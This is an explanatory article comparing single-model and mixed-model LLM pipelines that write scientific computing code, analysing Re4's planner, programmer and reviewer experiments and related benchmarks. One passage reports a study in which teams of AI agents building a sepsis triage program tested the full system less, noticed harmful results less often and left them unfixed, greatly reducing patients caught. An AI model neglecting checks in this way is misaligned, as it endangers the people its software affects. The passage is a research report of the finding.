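# Using different language models in different roles for scientific computing: does it improve accuracy over a single model?

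## What is being compared

Scientific computing uses computers to solve mathematical problems from science and engineering that can rarely be solved exactly by hand, such as how air flows around a wing, how heat spreads through a plate, or how a beam bends under load. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write the code for such problems. Some systems use one model for everything, while others use one model to plan the numerical method, another to write the program, and another to evaluate the program and its output. A *mixed-model pipeline* is a system in which at least two different language models fill different roles. Its builders hope a second model will catch mistakes the first one misses.

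It is hard to test fairly whether combining different models improves accuracy, because experiments usually change three things at once. Compared with one model that answers once, a mixed-model pipeline divides the work into roles, makes more model calls, and uses different models. Any of these could improve the results on its own, so it remains an open question how much of a measured gain comes from the difference between the models.

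### From a described problem to numbers

Many problems in scientific computing take the form of partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. Wan, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, explain that a human expert working on such a problem has to turn physical assumptions into equations, choose and implement a numerical method, and judge whether the result makes physical sense. A language model that takes over the work has to do the same.

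Burgers' equation is a small standard example. It describes a velocity u that varies along a line and over time:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x²

The term u ∂u/∂x carries the fluid at its own speed, so fast fluid catches up with slow fluid and the velocity profile steepens. The right-hand side represents viscosity, or internal friction, which smooths the profile. *Re4* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2025) describes a system with a Consultant, a Programmer and a Reviewer. The paper sets this equation on the interval from −1 to 1 for one unit of time, with ν = 0.01/π (about 0.0032), a starting velocity of −sin(πx) and zero velocity at both ends. The prompt was for "a stable and efficient method" and a plot, and it left every numerical choice open.

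Those choices matter here because the solution develops a very steep front. The fluid on the left moves right, the fluid on the right moves left, and the two streams meet in the middle. The front forms there after about a third of the time interval, and its width is of the same order as ν. The model has to replace the derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid points, choose in advance a grid fine enough for the front and a time step short enough to keep the calculation stable, and then write the program.

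The program can fail in three ways:

- **It crashes.** If the code subtracts a list of 199 interior values from a list of 201, Python stops with an error. In one Re4 run on a harder problem, the flow past a cylinder, the velocity array measured 221 by 120 and the array marking the cylinder 120 by 221, and the solver stopped before its first time step.
- **It returns non-numbers.** With too long a time step, small errors grow at every step until the values overflow. The program finishes normally and hands back an array of "NaN", the computer's code for "not a number".
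- **It runs and is wrong.** Suppose the code leaves out the term u ∂u/∂x. No front ever forms; the sine wave stays where it is and loses about 3% of its height. The plot looks perfectly respectable.

*Automated Code Development for PDE Solvers Using Large Language Models* (2025) documents a real example of the last mistake, in which a multi-agent system dropped the corresponding term from a related equation and a peak that should have drifted downstream stood still. A subtler mistake is to use a simple and very stable differencing scheme that, on a grid of 100 cells, smears the front in Burgers' equation by adding artificial viscosity that can reach about three times the true viscosity.

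The same failure can occur in other kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues also set a system of linear equations built on the Hilbert matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is 1/(i+j−1). This matrix is ill-conditioned, so tiny errors in the input become huge errors in the solution. Beyond about 12 unknowns, the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic is enough to spoil the answer, but a routine solver can still return numbers that look like a solution. Another task was to fit data from 90 laser-melting experiments by finding the combination of seven physical quantities that best predicts the shape of the cavity a laser makes in metal. One program by the model DeepSeek-R1 contained a wrong exponent, which left a unit of length in a formula that should have had no units, so the formula was wrong however well it fit the data.

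### Two measures that can move apart

The *execution success rate* is the share of runs whose code finishes and returns numbers, whether or not they are accurate. It registers crashes and NaNs and is blind to everything else. For accuracy, the usual measure is the *relative L2 error*, the size of the difference between computed and reference solution divided by the size of the reference:

relative L2 error = √( Σ (computedᵢ − referenceᵢ)² / Σ referenceᵢ² )

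The sums run over all grid points. An error of 0.02 means the solution is off by 2% overall, and a program that returns zero everywhere has an error of exactly 1. The reference is an exact solution where one exists and otherwise a much more careful computation.

Experimenters often average the error over successful runs only, because a crashed run has no error to average. The mean error can then rise even though no single run got worse. Suppose six of ten runs finish, each with an error of 0.03, and after a round of review three more finish, each with an error of 0.20. The execution success rate rises from 60% to 90%, but the mean error nearly triples, to 0.087. Something similar happened in Re4 on the Sod shock tube, a test in which high-pressure gas bursts into low-pressure gas. Between the first and second revisions, the mean error rose slightly with all three models that Cheng and colleagues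 tried as Programmer (from 0.064 to 0.070 with Gemini-2.5-flash, for instance). They attributed the rise to inaccurate solutions from runs that had only just become executable. Reporting the share of *all* runs with an error below a fixed threshold avoids this problem. With a threshold of 0.05, that share is 60% both before and after the review in the invented example.

Careful benchmarks measure whether a program runs separately from whether its answer is accurate. *SciML Agents* (2025) lists execution rate, accuracy and relative L2 error in separate columns. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a set of 645 solver-writing problems, applies three tests in sequence: the program must run, its relative L2 error must in general stay within ten times that of a baseline solver, and it must take no more than three times as long as the baseline. The weakest models failed almost entirely at the first test. With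 the software library Firedrake, 40.2% of the programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, ran but missed the accuracy target, and only 32.4% passed every test. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) also reports that, for programs that solve quantum problems, the bottleneck shifts from running the code to getting correct results as models improve.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method that computes stresses and motions by dividing a body into small pieces. The best model wrote correct code in 87.1% of its attempts without running it. When six of the models could also run, test and revise their code, 249 finished submissions were still wrong, and in 71 of these (28.5%) the model's tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with its code. Kimi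 K3, for example, misread a material parameter and then used the same misreading to calculate the expected results, so its tests passed. A second model that tends to make different mistakes might have caught the error, which is the best reason to use one.

### Four designs and what separates them

Four designs recur in the experiments. In the table, each row changes one thing relative to the row above it.

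| Design | Models | Calls per problem | Review | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | one | one | none | – |
| Single model, more samples | one | several, independent | none; a fixed rule picks the answer | extra calls |
| Single-model loop | one | several, each building on the last | by the same model | roles and feedback |
| Mixed-model pipeline | two or more | several, each building on the last | usually by another model | model difference |

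Comparing a single pass with repeated samples from the same model shows how much extra calls help. Comparing repeated samples with a single-model loop shows what the roles add, and comparing that loop with a mixed-model pipeline shows what the second model adds. These comparisons are valid only if everything else stays fixed, which takes some care.

One difficulty is choosing a rule to pick among samples. The usual rule is *majority voting*, which takes the most frequent answer and suits questions with short answers. The outputs of two correct solvers for Burgers' equation will differ in some decimal place, so a vote among them needs a tolerance. For free-form output such as code, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) recommends a different baseline in *PACE*, an accounting scheme for such experiments. In this baseline, one more model call reads all the samples and selects or merges them.

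The budget is a larger difficulty, because a team of K agents working for T rounds makes roughly K times T calls where a single pass makes one. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) deals with this by running the single agent first, counting its calls, and stopping each team after the same number. But the same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens (the word fragments in which providers count text), because the members of a team read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a debate among five copies of one model over three rounds made 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 independent samples. Prices also differ between models. The 15 models that Hamdi and colleagues tested cost between $0.28 and $55 per million tokens of output. Researchers who run an *equal-budget comparison*, in which the single model gets the same budget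 as the pipeline, therefore have to state whether they measure the budget in calls, tokens or dollars.

Both sides of a comparison should have the same tools, as well as the same budget. A loop normally runs its code and feeds the error messages back to the model. Those messages come from the Python interpreter, so a single model could receive them too.

Moving from a single-model loop to a mixed-model pipeline adds a complication, because different models usually differ in strength. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 problems when it fills every role, model B solves 80 in the same loop, and a pipeline with A as Programmer and B as Reviewer solves 75. The pipeline does better than A alone but worse than B alone. An experiment that reports only the comparison with A has measured the benefit of bringing in a better model. To show that the combination itself helps, experimenters have to run each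 model alone in the loop and compare the pipeline with the better of the two.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, come close to separating the effect of different personas from that of different models. They fixed the total number of calls and independently varied whether the agents had different personas in their prompts and whether they ran on different models. On ARC, a set of science exam questions, identical agents that voted on the answer reached 81.3%. Different personas on one model gave 81.5%, different models without personas 83.8%, and both together 87.5%. The joint gain of about six points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, so it can't be uniquely divided between personas and models. The single-model figures are also averages over three models, so they don't show how the mixture compares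 with the best of the three. The test used small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that voted or debated, and none of them wrote or reviewed code.

The most common comparison, a mixed-model pipeline against a single pass (the top and bottom rows of the table), changes roles, calls and models all at once. One run of Re4 with two rounds of revision takes at least six model calls: one to the Consultant, three to the Programmer and two to the Reviewer. If it beats a single call, any of these three changes may be responsible. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule is that a gain counts only against a baseline with at least as many resources, while a pipeline that fails to beat a baseline with fewer resources has shown no gain. Multi-agent systems beat a single pass in 123 published comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared against a baseline that drew several samples.

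In a recent study, Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write finite element code while Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, and then swapped the two. They also ran each model alone in a single pass, but not alone in a loop, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the second model from that of the loop. They call for a comparison at equal compute.

### Where the idea comes from

Assigning professional roles to language models goes back to 2023. MetaGPT (Hong et al.) wrote a software team's standard procedures into prompts and had agents in different roles pass structured documents from one to the next. Self-Refine (Madaan et al.) had one model criticise and redraft its own output, while ChatEval (Chan et al.) had a panel of agents with assigned roles debate the quality of a text. *Simulating Expert Discussions with Multi-agent for Enhanced Scientific Problem Solving* (Li, Chang and Le, 2024)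 applied the panel approach to scientific questions. Each model answered as an expert in some field, agreement counted as a sign of confidence, and disagreement led to a discussion. In the same year, MechAgents divided planning, mechanics, coding and criticism among agents to solve elasticity problems, and MetaOpenFOAM used a similar division of work for fluid flow.

This early work provides little evidence about current systems. The models of the time produced rough program templates that people had to debug, so a reviewer that only repaired crashes could make a large difference. MechAgents also ran all four of its roles on GPT-4, which makes it a single-model loop. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) points out that methods such as Self-Refine showed several calls can do better than one, but left open whether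 the gain came from the structure, variety among the calls or the strength of the model.

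## How a pipeline with a planner, a programmer and a reviewer works

Re4 is a useful example because its paper includes the prompts and lists what each role receives and returns. Cheng and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2025 and have revised it since. The system is named for its four stages of rewriting, resolution, review and revision. The Consultant rewrites the problem, the Programmer solves it and later revises the solution, and the Reviewer judges it. An ordinary script, without a language model, runs the code between these steps.

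| Step | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | original problem | expanded problem statement; several solution plans |
| Programmer, first draft | original problem, expanded statement, plans | short technical specification; complete Python script |
| Execution tool | script | printed output, warnings, error messages, figures |
| Reviewer | original problem, expanded statement, specification, script, execution report | accept or revise; a summary; a list of comments |
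| Programmer, revision | original problem, latest specification and script, execution report, comments | new specification and script |

Nothing in the table requires a second model. One model could fill all three roles, with a different prompt for each, and messages would still pass between the same roles.

### From the problem to a reviewed program

The Consultant is prompted to restate the problem without changing its meaning, identify the mathematical and numerical difficulties, and propose a variety of strategies as pseudocode or numbered steps. For Burgers' equation, the restatement might mention the steep front, and the plans might include both a simple, stable scheme and a more accurate one that is harder to program.

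The Programmer chooses a plan and implements it. Its prompt requires quantitative output, either printed figures or labelled plots. This output is important because the Reviewer has little besides the code and whatever it prints to base its review on. Every answer from the Programmer follows a fixed schema, so the system can extract the script from the surrounding explanation and pass it directly to the Python interpreter.

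The Reviewer then either accepts the code or asks for a revision. It should accept only if the code runs without errors, the results are correct and no major issue remains. It labels each comment "runtime" for execution failures, "structure" for code quality, or "accuracy" for precision, stability and convergence. In each comment, it also describes the issue, grades it as major or minor, and recommends a fix. Major issues are those that stop the program or invalidate its results.

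In an optional step, a model that can read images describes the program's figures in words for the Reviewer. Plots can show faults that don't appear in an error log. In one run on flow past a cylinder, the program finished normally, but after the first revision its plot showed bands of slow fluid along the upper and lower edges, where the fluid should have slipped past freely. The second revision reapplied the boundary condition after the pressure calculation, and the bands disappeared from the plot.

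If the Reviewer asks for a revision, the Programmer receives the comments and is told to find the root cause of the failure and follow the recommendations exactly. The new script runs, and the cycle repeats. In ordinary use, the cycle ends when the Reviewer accepts the script, but in their experiments Cheng and colleagues forced exactly two rounds of revision whatever the Reviewer decided, so that they could compare the stages. Their results therefore don't show whether the Reviewer accepts scripts at the right time, and a forced revision can make a working program worse.

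### What each role does not see

The roles share no chat history, and each call receives only the inputs in the table. Cheng and colleagues keep the histories separate because models tend to lose track of details in long conversations, and because a Reviewer that took no part in writing the code has to judge it from the text and the results alone. Separate histories also keep the prompts short. In the cylinder task, the Programmer's prompt grew only from an average of about 8,150 tokens at the first revision to 8,680 at the second, because it included only the latest draft.

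When people call a reviewer independent, this separation is often part of what they mean. It comes from the prompts, not the choice of model, so a fresh session of the Programmer's own model would have it too.

Logs need trimming for a similar reason. A solver that advances in small time steps may print a line at every step, and thousands of nearly identical lines can fill a prompt. In the first version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues warned that DeepSeek-R1 would probably fail to give a valid answer to such a prompt. Re4 therefore keeps roughly the first and last 800 characters of a log and replaces the rest with a marker. The ends usually hold the most useful information, such as where an error arose and whether the calculation had converged when it stopped. But if a solver takes 2,000 steps and its values first overflow at step 900, Re4 removes the line that shows when the overflow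 began.

For the differential equations, the Reviewer also works without the reference solution, which the experimenters use to score the finished programs but never give to the pipeline. By contrast, CodePDE, an earlier system in which a single model writes and improves solvers, measures the error of its programs against the true solution after they run and feeds the number back to the model. Cheng and colleagues object that scientists facing a new problem rarely have a true solution to compare with. Their Reviewer has to infer accuracy from indirect signs, such as the choice of scheme or the shape of a curve.

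Cheng and colleagues inspected Burgers programs after two rounds of review and found that those written by GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash still used a first-order "upwind" scheme, which smears the front when the grid is coarse. The scheme does little harm on a fine enough grid, but without an error figure the Reviewer can only estimate the harm.

The Hilbert matrix task is an exception because its prompt gives the exact solution, a list of ones, and asks the program to print its error against that list. The execution report then contains the true error, so the Reviewer can see directly which methods failed. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence of how well the Reviewer judges accuracy when the exact solution is unknown.

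### Two repairs

In the cylinder run that stopped before its first time step, one error message led to the discovery of a wider fault. GPT-5-mini was the Programmer. The task called for a staggered grid, which stores the pressure at the centre of each cell, the horizontal velocity on the cell's left and right edges, and the vertical velocity on its top and bottom edges. Neighbouring cells share an edge, so a row of 220 cells has 221 left and right edges in total. On a grid of 220 by 120 cells, the horizontal velocity therefore fills an array of 221 by 120.

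The program also needed a mask χ, an array that is 1 inside the cylinder and 0 outside. The mask enters the equation for the velocity through a penalty term,

−(χ/η) u

where η is a very small number. Inside the cylinder this term outweighs all the others and drives the velocity to zero, and outside it vanishes. It works only if the same entry of both arrays refers to the same point in space. GPT-5-mini's program had swapped the mask's two directions.

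Swapping the directions back would have removed the error message but left a second fault, in how the program numbered the points. To solve for the velocity, the program unrolls the array into a single column of 221 × 120 = 26,520 numbers and sets up a matrix with one row for each. It can number the points row by row or column by column. If the matrix uses one order and the column of numbers uses the other, the equations act on the wrong points. The sizes still match, so this mistake may not produce an error message. The review covered the numbering as well as the shapes, and the revised program corrected both while keeping its numerical method.

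The first revision ran, but it reset the velocity inside the cylinder to zero after each pressure calculation. This step is questionable because the pressure calculation is meant to ensure that as much fluid leaves each cell as enters it, and overwriting velocities afterwards can upset that balance. The second revision dropped the reset and relied on the penalty term. It also changed the pressure correction, so the effect of either change on its own is unknown. Cheng and colleagues treat this task as a qualitative demonstration. They had no reference solution and judged the flow by whether it developed the expected trail of vortices.

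The other repair concerns the wrong exponent in DeepSeek-R1's formula for the laser-made cavity, or keyhole. The seven quantities to be combined are the effective laser power P, the scan speed V, the beam radius r, the thermal diffusivity α, the density ρ, the heat capacity C and the temperature difference ΔT. With the exponent of the scan speed fixed at one, every candidate has the form

Pᵃ · V · rᵇ · αᶜ · ρᵈ · Cᶠ · ΔTᵍ

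For the units to cancel, the exponents must satisfy four conditions:

- mass: a + d = 0
- temperature: g − f = 0
- time: −3a − 1 − c − 2f = 0
- length: 2a + 1 + b + 2c − 3d + 2f = 0

The first three equations give d = −a, g = f and c = −3a − 2f − 1. Substituting these into the last one gives b = a + 2f + 1. Only a and f remain free, so a program can try many values of each, calculate the other exponents, and keep the candidate that fits the data best.

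DeepSeek-R1's first draft used the formula b = a + 2f + 2, which gave every candidate one extra factor of length. The established answer has a = −2 and f = 2, with an exponent of 3 for the beam radius. The faulty formula gives 4 for these values, so the candidates did not include the correct combination. The revision corrected the formula and left the rest of the search unchanged.

To find such a mistake, someone has to redo the algebra or count the units. For this task, Cheng and colleagues had the Reviewer check the units, the limits on the exponents and the quality of the fit.

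Both repairs show that the loop can fix more than the visible symptom, but not that the Reviewer had to be a different model. GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-R1 might have found the same fault by reviewing its own draft in a fresh session, but the paper reports no such run.

### Choosing a model for each role

Cheng and colleagues assigned models to roles in Re4 largely for practical reasons. They preferred GPT-4.1-mini as both Consultant and Reviewer because it handles long texts well and answers quickly. The Reviewer's prompt can exceed 4,500 tokens once it includes the expanded problem, the code and the execution report. As Programmers, DeepSeek-R1 produced about 20 to 35 tokens per second, GPT-4.1-mini 70 to 100, and Gemini-2.5-flash 110 to 130. Cheng and colleagues did not choose the Reviewer for its skill at finding errors or because its mistakes differ from the Programmer's.

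In Re4, the Consultant and the Reviewer both run on GPT-4.1-mini, so Re4 becomes a single-model loop when the Programmer does too. When the Programmer runs on a different model, the code is reviewed by a model that didn't write it, but no second model reviews the plan.

For the cylinder task, Cheng and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, as the Programmer because most models could not keep track of the long chain of indices. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the larger model as the verifier instead. The paper is mainly about training teams of models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct final answers. One of its teams answers factual questions from a collection of documents. A verifier decides whether the evidence is sufficient, a search agent looks for more, and an answer agent writes the reply.

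In the baseline, all three agents ran on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The mixed team kept that model as the verifier but used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which costs a fifth as much per token, for searching and answering. The mixed team had nearly the same accuracy as the baseline, but its cost was 41.8% lower and its response time was 31.6% shorter.

This result doesn't show that a coding pipeline should save its best model for the Reviewer. The verifier in Dr. MAS decides which agent acts next at each turn, whereas Re4's Reviewer comments on a finished draft. Writing a solver is also harder than composing a short answer from retrieved text. Feng and colleagues did not test a small verifier with larger models below it, so even for their own task, the experiment doesn't show that the larger model matters most in verification.

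A more ambitious approach is to measure which models work well together. Sanchez and Hitaj (2025), in *LLM Chemistry Estimation for Multi-LLM Recommendation*, define the benefit of a model as the amount by which it lowers a group's "cost", a penalty for poor answers and unreliable models. The "chemistry" between models a and b is the change in a's benefit when b joins the group:

chemistry(a, b) = max over X of |benefit of a in X − benefit of a in X with b| / cost of X with a and b

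Here X is any group formed from the remaining models. The score is zero for models that perform identically. It uses the absolute difference, so it is high when model b makes model a either more useful or superfluous. In the paper's worked example, model a's benefit drops from 0.08 to 0.01 when model b joins, and the pair scores 1.4.

The test results were mixed too. Compared with the best simpler selection method, choosing models by chemistry raised accuracy by 14.9% for groups of five that judged the credibility of political statements. It lowered accuracy by 30% for groups of three that summarised medical conversations, and made no difference in program repair, where every group scored perfectly. All the models in a group worked on the same task, so Sanchez and Hitaj do not show which model should plan and which should review.

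### Six roles instead of three

Re4 writes its solvers from scratch, but other systems operate existing simulation software, which changes what the roles have to do. *SwarmFoam* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses six agents to run OpenFOAM, an open-source fluid dynamics program that takes its instructions from a folder of text files. Separate files define the mesh, the starting velocity and pressure, and the numerical schemes.

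The Observer turns the user's text and any drawing into a written description of the geometry and the physics. The Architect looks up a similar case in a library, then picks a solver and lists the files the new case needs. The InputWriter writes the files in a fixed order and checks each against the earlier ones it depends on, so that a boundary has the same name in every file. The Runner starts the simulation and collects errors. If the simulation fails, the Reviewer diagnoses the failure and identifies the file at fault. The ParaMaster writes code to plot the results.

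The Observer and the Architect together do roughly the Consultant's work. The agents communicate by posting messages to a common space, and each responds only to certain kinds of message. For instance, the InputWriter writes new files when the Architect posts a plan and corrects old ones when the Reviewer posts a diagnosis.

The two Reviewers work differently. SwarmFoam's Reviewer first applies fixed rules for a few known problems, such as a mesh that was never created. It then passes only the first error in the log to a language model, on the assumption that this error caused the later ones. In one combustion case, the first error was a missing setting called "rhoFinal", and the Reviewer directed the InputWriter to the file that lacked it. Yang and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems that submit every error at once and then rewrite many files. SwarmFoam may need more rounds of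 correction, but it changes less in each one.

If the simulation finishes, SwarmFoam's Reviewer sends the case on for plotting or ends the run. It does not check accuracy, so a simulation that runs but gives wrong results would pass, whichever model filled the role. Yang and colleagues list accuracy checks as future work.

Like MechAgents, SwarmFoam ran its loop on a single model in its main tests. The paper's subtitle refers to "multiple types" of language model, and the system has separate connections for text models and models that read images, but both connections used Gemini-2.5-flash in those tests.

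### Where the design breaks

Cheng and colleagues point out that if the Consultant proposes a bad strategy, the Reviewer may be unable to steer the Programmer away from it. Requests for revision go back to the Programmer and never to the Consultant, so nobody draws up new plans. The Reviewer also reads the Consultant's expanded statement alongside the original problem. If that statement misdescribes a boundary condition, the Programmer and the Reviewer both start from the same mistake, and using different models for the two roles offers only limited protection. Cheng and colleagues intend to let runs that keep failing return to the planning stage.

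A bad plan does less harm when it causes a visible failure. In SwarmFoam, most missing-file errors came from the Architect's list of files. OpenFOAM stops when a required file is missing, so the Reviewer can have it added without redoing the plan. A plan that leads to a smooth but inaccurate solution produces no such error.

Keeping each role's prompt short and separate also loses information. Re4's Programmer receives the Consultant's alternative plans only when it writes the first draft. If the chosen method proves unsuitable, the Programmer no longer has the other plans in its prompt when it revises the code, and the Reviewer can't point to them because it never received them. The prompt for the second revision includes the latest comments but not those from the first round, so the Programmer could undo an earlier repair with no record that the repair was deliberate.

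A handoff can also help if it puts information into a better form. Yang and colleagues gave the drawing directly to the InputWriter, without a written description from the Observer. Far fewer simulations succeeded, because the InputWriter lost details of the geometry while also writing the mesh file.

The last weakness also occurs in human organisations, where people check less when they expect someone else to do it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found the same pattern in teams of AI agents. In their main experiment, agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. Either one agent did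 all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two weaker models, the gaps were about 1 and 5 points. The teams tested the complete program less often than the single agents, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points, and these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles, the connection between these behaviours and the gap was weaker.

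Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers for each programmer, programmers that reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, but this was no more reliable. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it.

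These experiments involved a conflict between safety and cost, not numerical accuracy, and every team ran on a single model. Re4 also avoids the worst of the problem because its execution tool runs the complete program in every round and the Reviewer judges all of it. A Programmer might still test its own code less when a Reviewer follows, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure this. The risk is greater in a pipeline that splits a large simulation among several programmers, with one writing the mesh, another the solver and a third the boundary conditions. Each part may pass its own review without anyone checking that the parts solve the same problem. Using a different model for the reviewer would not fix that unless one of the roles also had to check the combined result and had the authority to correct it.

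## What the Re4 experiments show about using different models

Cheng and colleagues designed their experiments to test review, but they also partly test whether using different models helps. GPT-4.1-mini was always the Consultant and the Reviewer, so the runs in which it also wrote the code can serve as a control for the mixed pairs, in which Gemini-2.5-flash or DeepSeek-R1 was the Programmer. If a second model brought a large benefit, the mixed pairs should have gained clearly more from review than GPT-4.1-mini gained from reviewing its own code. On average they gained about two points more, which is well within the noise.

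### Ten tasks and four stages

Six of the ten tasks are equations with a reference solution. They are Burgers' equation, the Sod shock tube, the Poisson and Helmholtz equations on a rectangle with four circular holes, fluid circulating in a box under a moving lid (the "lid-driven cavity"), and a flow that pulses into a channel ("unsteady Navier–Stokes", after the equations of fluid motion). The other four are the flow past a cylinder, the Hilbert systems, the search for a formula for the laser-made keyhole, and a similar search for the quantity that predicts heat transfer in a layer of fluid heated from below.

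Cheng and colleagues ran each task 8 or 12 times but left out runs in which a call to a model failed, so some rates are based on fewer runs. For example, 56% and 89% appear repeatedly, which is consistent with 5 out of 9 and 8 out of 9 runs.

The Re4 experiments measured success at four stages: after the Programmer worked alone in a single pass, after it wrote a draft from the Consultant's plans, and after each of two forced rounds of review and revision. The table leaves out the stage after the first revision. For the six equations, it gives the execution success rate. For the Hilbert systems, success means that every entry of the solution was off by less than 0.01, and for the keyhole it means getting the correct formula.

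| Success rate (%): single pass → draft with plans → second revision | GPT-4.1-mini (single-model loop) | Gemini-2.5-flash (mixed) | DeepSeek-R1 (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 50 → 67 → 100 | 50 → 56 → 89 | 50 → 56 → 89 |
| Sod shock tube | 38 → 83 → 92 | 33 → 58 → 75 | 33 → 42 → 75 |
| Poisson | 67 → 89 → 100 | 60 → 75 → 100 | 63 → 75 → 100 |
| Helmholtz | 67 → 75 → 100 | 75 → 89 → 100 | 70 → 89 → 100 |
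| Lid-driven cavity | 13 → 44 → 67 | 33 → 58 → 75 | 20 → 42 → 67 |
| Unsteady Navier–Stokes | 13 → 37 → 63 | 13 → 25 → 63 | 25 → 50 → 63 |
| **Average of the six equations** | 41 → 66 → 87 | 44 → 60 → 84 | 44 → 59 → 82 |
| Hilbert systems | 0 → 0 → 57 | 15 → 32 → 43 | 0 → 11 → 46 |
| Keyhole | 13 → 25 → 75 | 33 → 67 → 89 | 20 → 38 → 88 |

Review improved the execution success rate, which was higher after the second revision than in the draft for all 18 combinations of equation and Programmer. The second round of review also helped, especially for DeepSeek-R1, whose average success rate rose by about 5 points in the first round and another 18 in the second.

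On the cylinder task, where GPT-5-mini was the Programmer, the execution success rate rose from 0% in a single pass to 9.1% with the Consultant's plans, 45.5% after one revision and 54.5% after two. Those figures fit 0, 1, 5 and 6 successful runs out of 11. On the heat-transfer task, GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose from 25% alone to 37% with plans and 75% after two revisions, again with the same model in every role.

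All of these models date from 2025. Fewer than half of the programs they wrote in a single pass for the six equations ran. The best of the newer models that Hamdi and colleagues tested usually wrote correct finite element code without running it, so a reviewer of current models' code probably has far fewer crashes to repair. The Re4 results are better evidence of the value of review when first drafts often fail than of how much it would add today.

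### The same model in all three roles

An earlier version of the paper assigns the roles the same way as the latest one and reports the same average success rates. Both versions describe the Reviewer as a model independent of the Programmer, which is true of the runs with Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 but not of the runs in which GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles.

On the six equations, review raised GPT-4.1-mini's average by 21 points when it reviewed its own code. The mixed pairs gained slightly more, with DeepSeek-R1's average rising by 23 points and Gemini's by 24. But GPT-4.1-mini started from a higher rate, so it had fewer failures left to repair. Measured by the share of failures removed, the single-model loop was slightly ahead, at 62% compared with 59% for Gemini and 57% for DeepSeek-R1.

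The planning stage allows a second comparison, because the Consultant was also GPT-4.1-mini. Its plans raised the average by about 24 points when GPT-4.1-mini wrote the code and by about 16 points for each of the other two Programmers. From a single pass to the second revision, the average rose by 46 points when GPT-4.1-mini filled every role and by about 40 for the mixed pairs. The single-model setup also finished with the highest average.

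The Hilbert systems show the largest contrast. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 0% to 57% after it reviewed its own first drafts. When GPT-4.1-mini reviewed the other models' drafts, Gemini rose from 32% to 43% and DeepSeek-R1 from 11% to 46%. GPT-4.1-mini could evidently recognise and repair its own poor choices of method, but this task made that unusually easy because the programs printed their true errors for the Reviewer to read.

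On the keyhole task, by contrast, both mixed pairs had higher final rates than the single-model loop, near 90% compared with 75%. But 75% and 88% differ by only one run out of eight. Review raised the rate by 50 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 50 for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 for Gemini, so again using a different model as Reviewer had no consistent advantage.

One weakness of the control is that moving from one column of the table to the next changes the Programmer as well as the relation between Programmer and Reviewer. If GPT-4.1-mini follows review comments better than Gemini does, it could match Gemini's gain even if its comments on its own code were worse than its comments on Gemini's. Separating the two effects would require testing all nine pairings of the three models as Programmer and Reviewer. Cheng and colleagues ran three, all with GPT-4.1-mini as Reviewer. The most informative missing runs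 are those in which Gemini or DeepSeek-R1 reviews its own code, because they would show directly what GPT-4.1-mini added as Reviewer.

On the cylinder task, GPT-5-mini went from 1 working program in 11 to 6 when a different, weaker model was the Reviewer, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to save money on review. But this task also had no run in which GPT-5-mini reviewed its own programs, so we can't tell whether the second model was needed.

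### How large a difference could the runs detect?

A success rate from a dozen runs is a rough estimate. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate that endless repetition would give, is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / N )

where p is the success rate and N the number of runs. For a true rate of 60%, this gives 14 percentage points with 12 runs and 17 points with 8. Averaging over six equations reduces the error to about 6 or 7 points.

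The comparison between a mixed pair and the single-model loop is noisier still, because it subtracts one gain from another and each gain is itself a difference between two averages. With the rates from the table and 12 runs per equation, the standard error of the difference between Gemini's gain and GPT-4.1-mini's is about 9 points if the results before and after review are unrelated. Each revised program is based on an earlier draft, so the results are related, which can reduce the noise. The standard error is still about 7 points in the most favourable case, where revision never breaks a working program.

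The measured difference is a little over 2 points. Even in the favourable case, its 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points to either side, so the results are compatible with a second model adding 15 points or subtracting 11. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the measured one, Cheng and colleagues would have needed roughly 800 runs per equation with each Programmer.

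The gain from review itself is 21 to 24 points, more than three times its standard error for each Programmer. The experiment therefore provides convincing evidence that the review loop helps, but almost none on whether a different Reviewer helps more.

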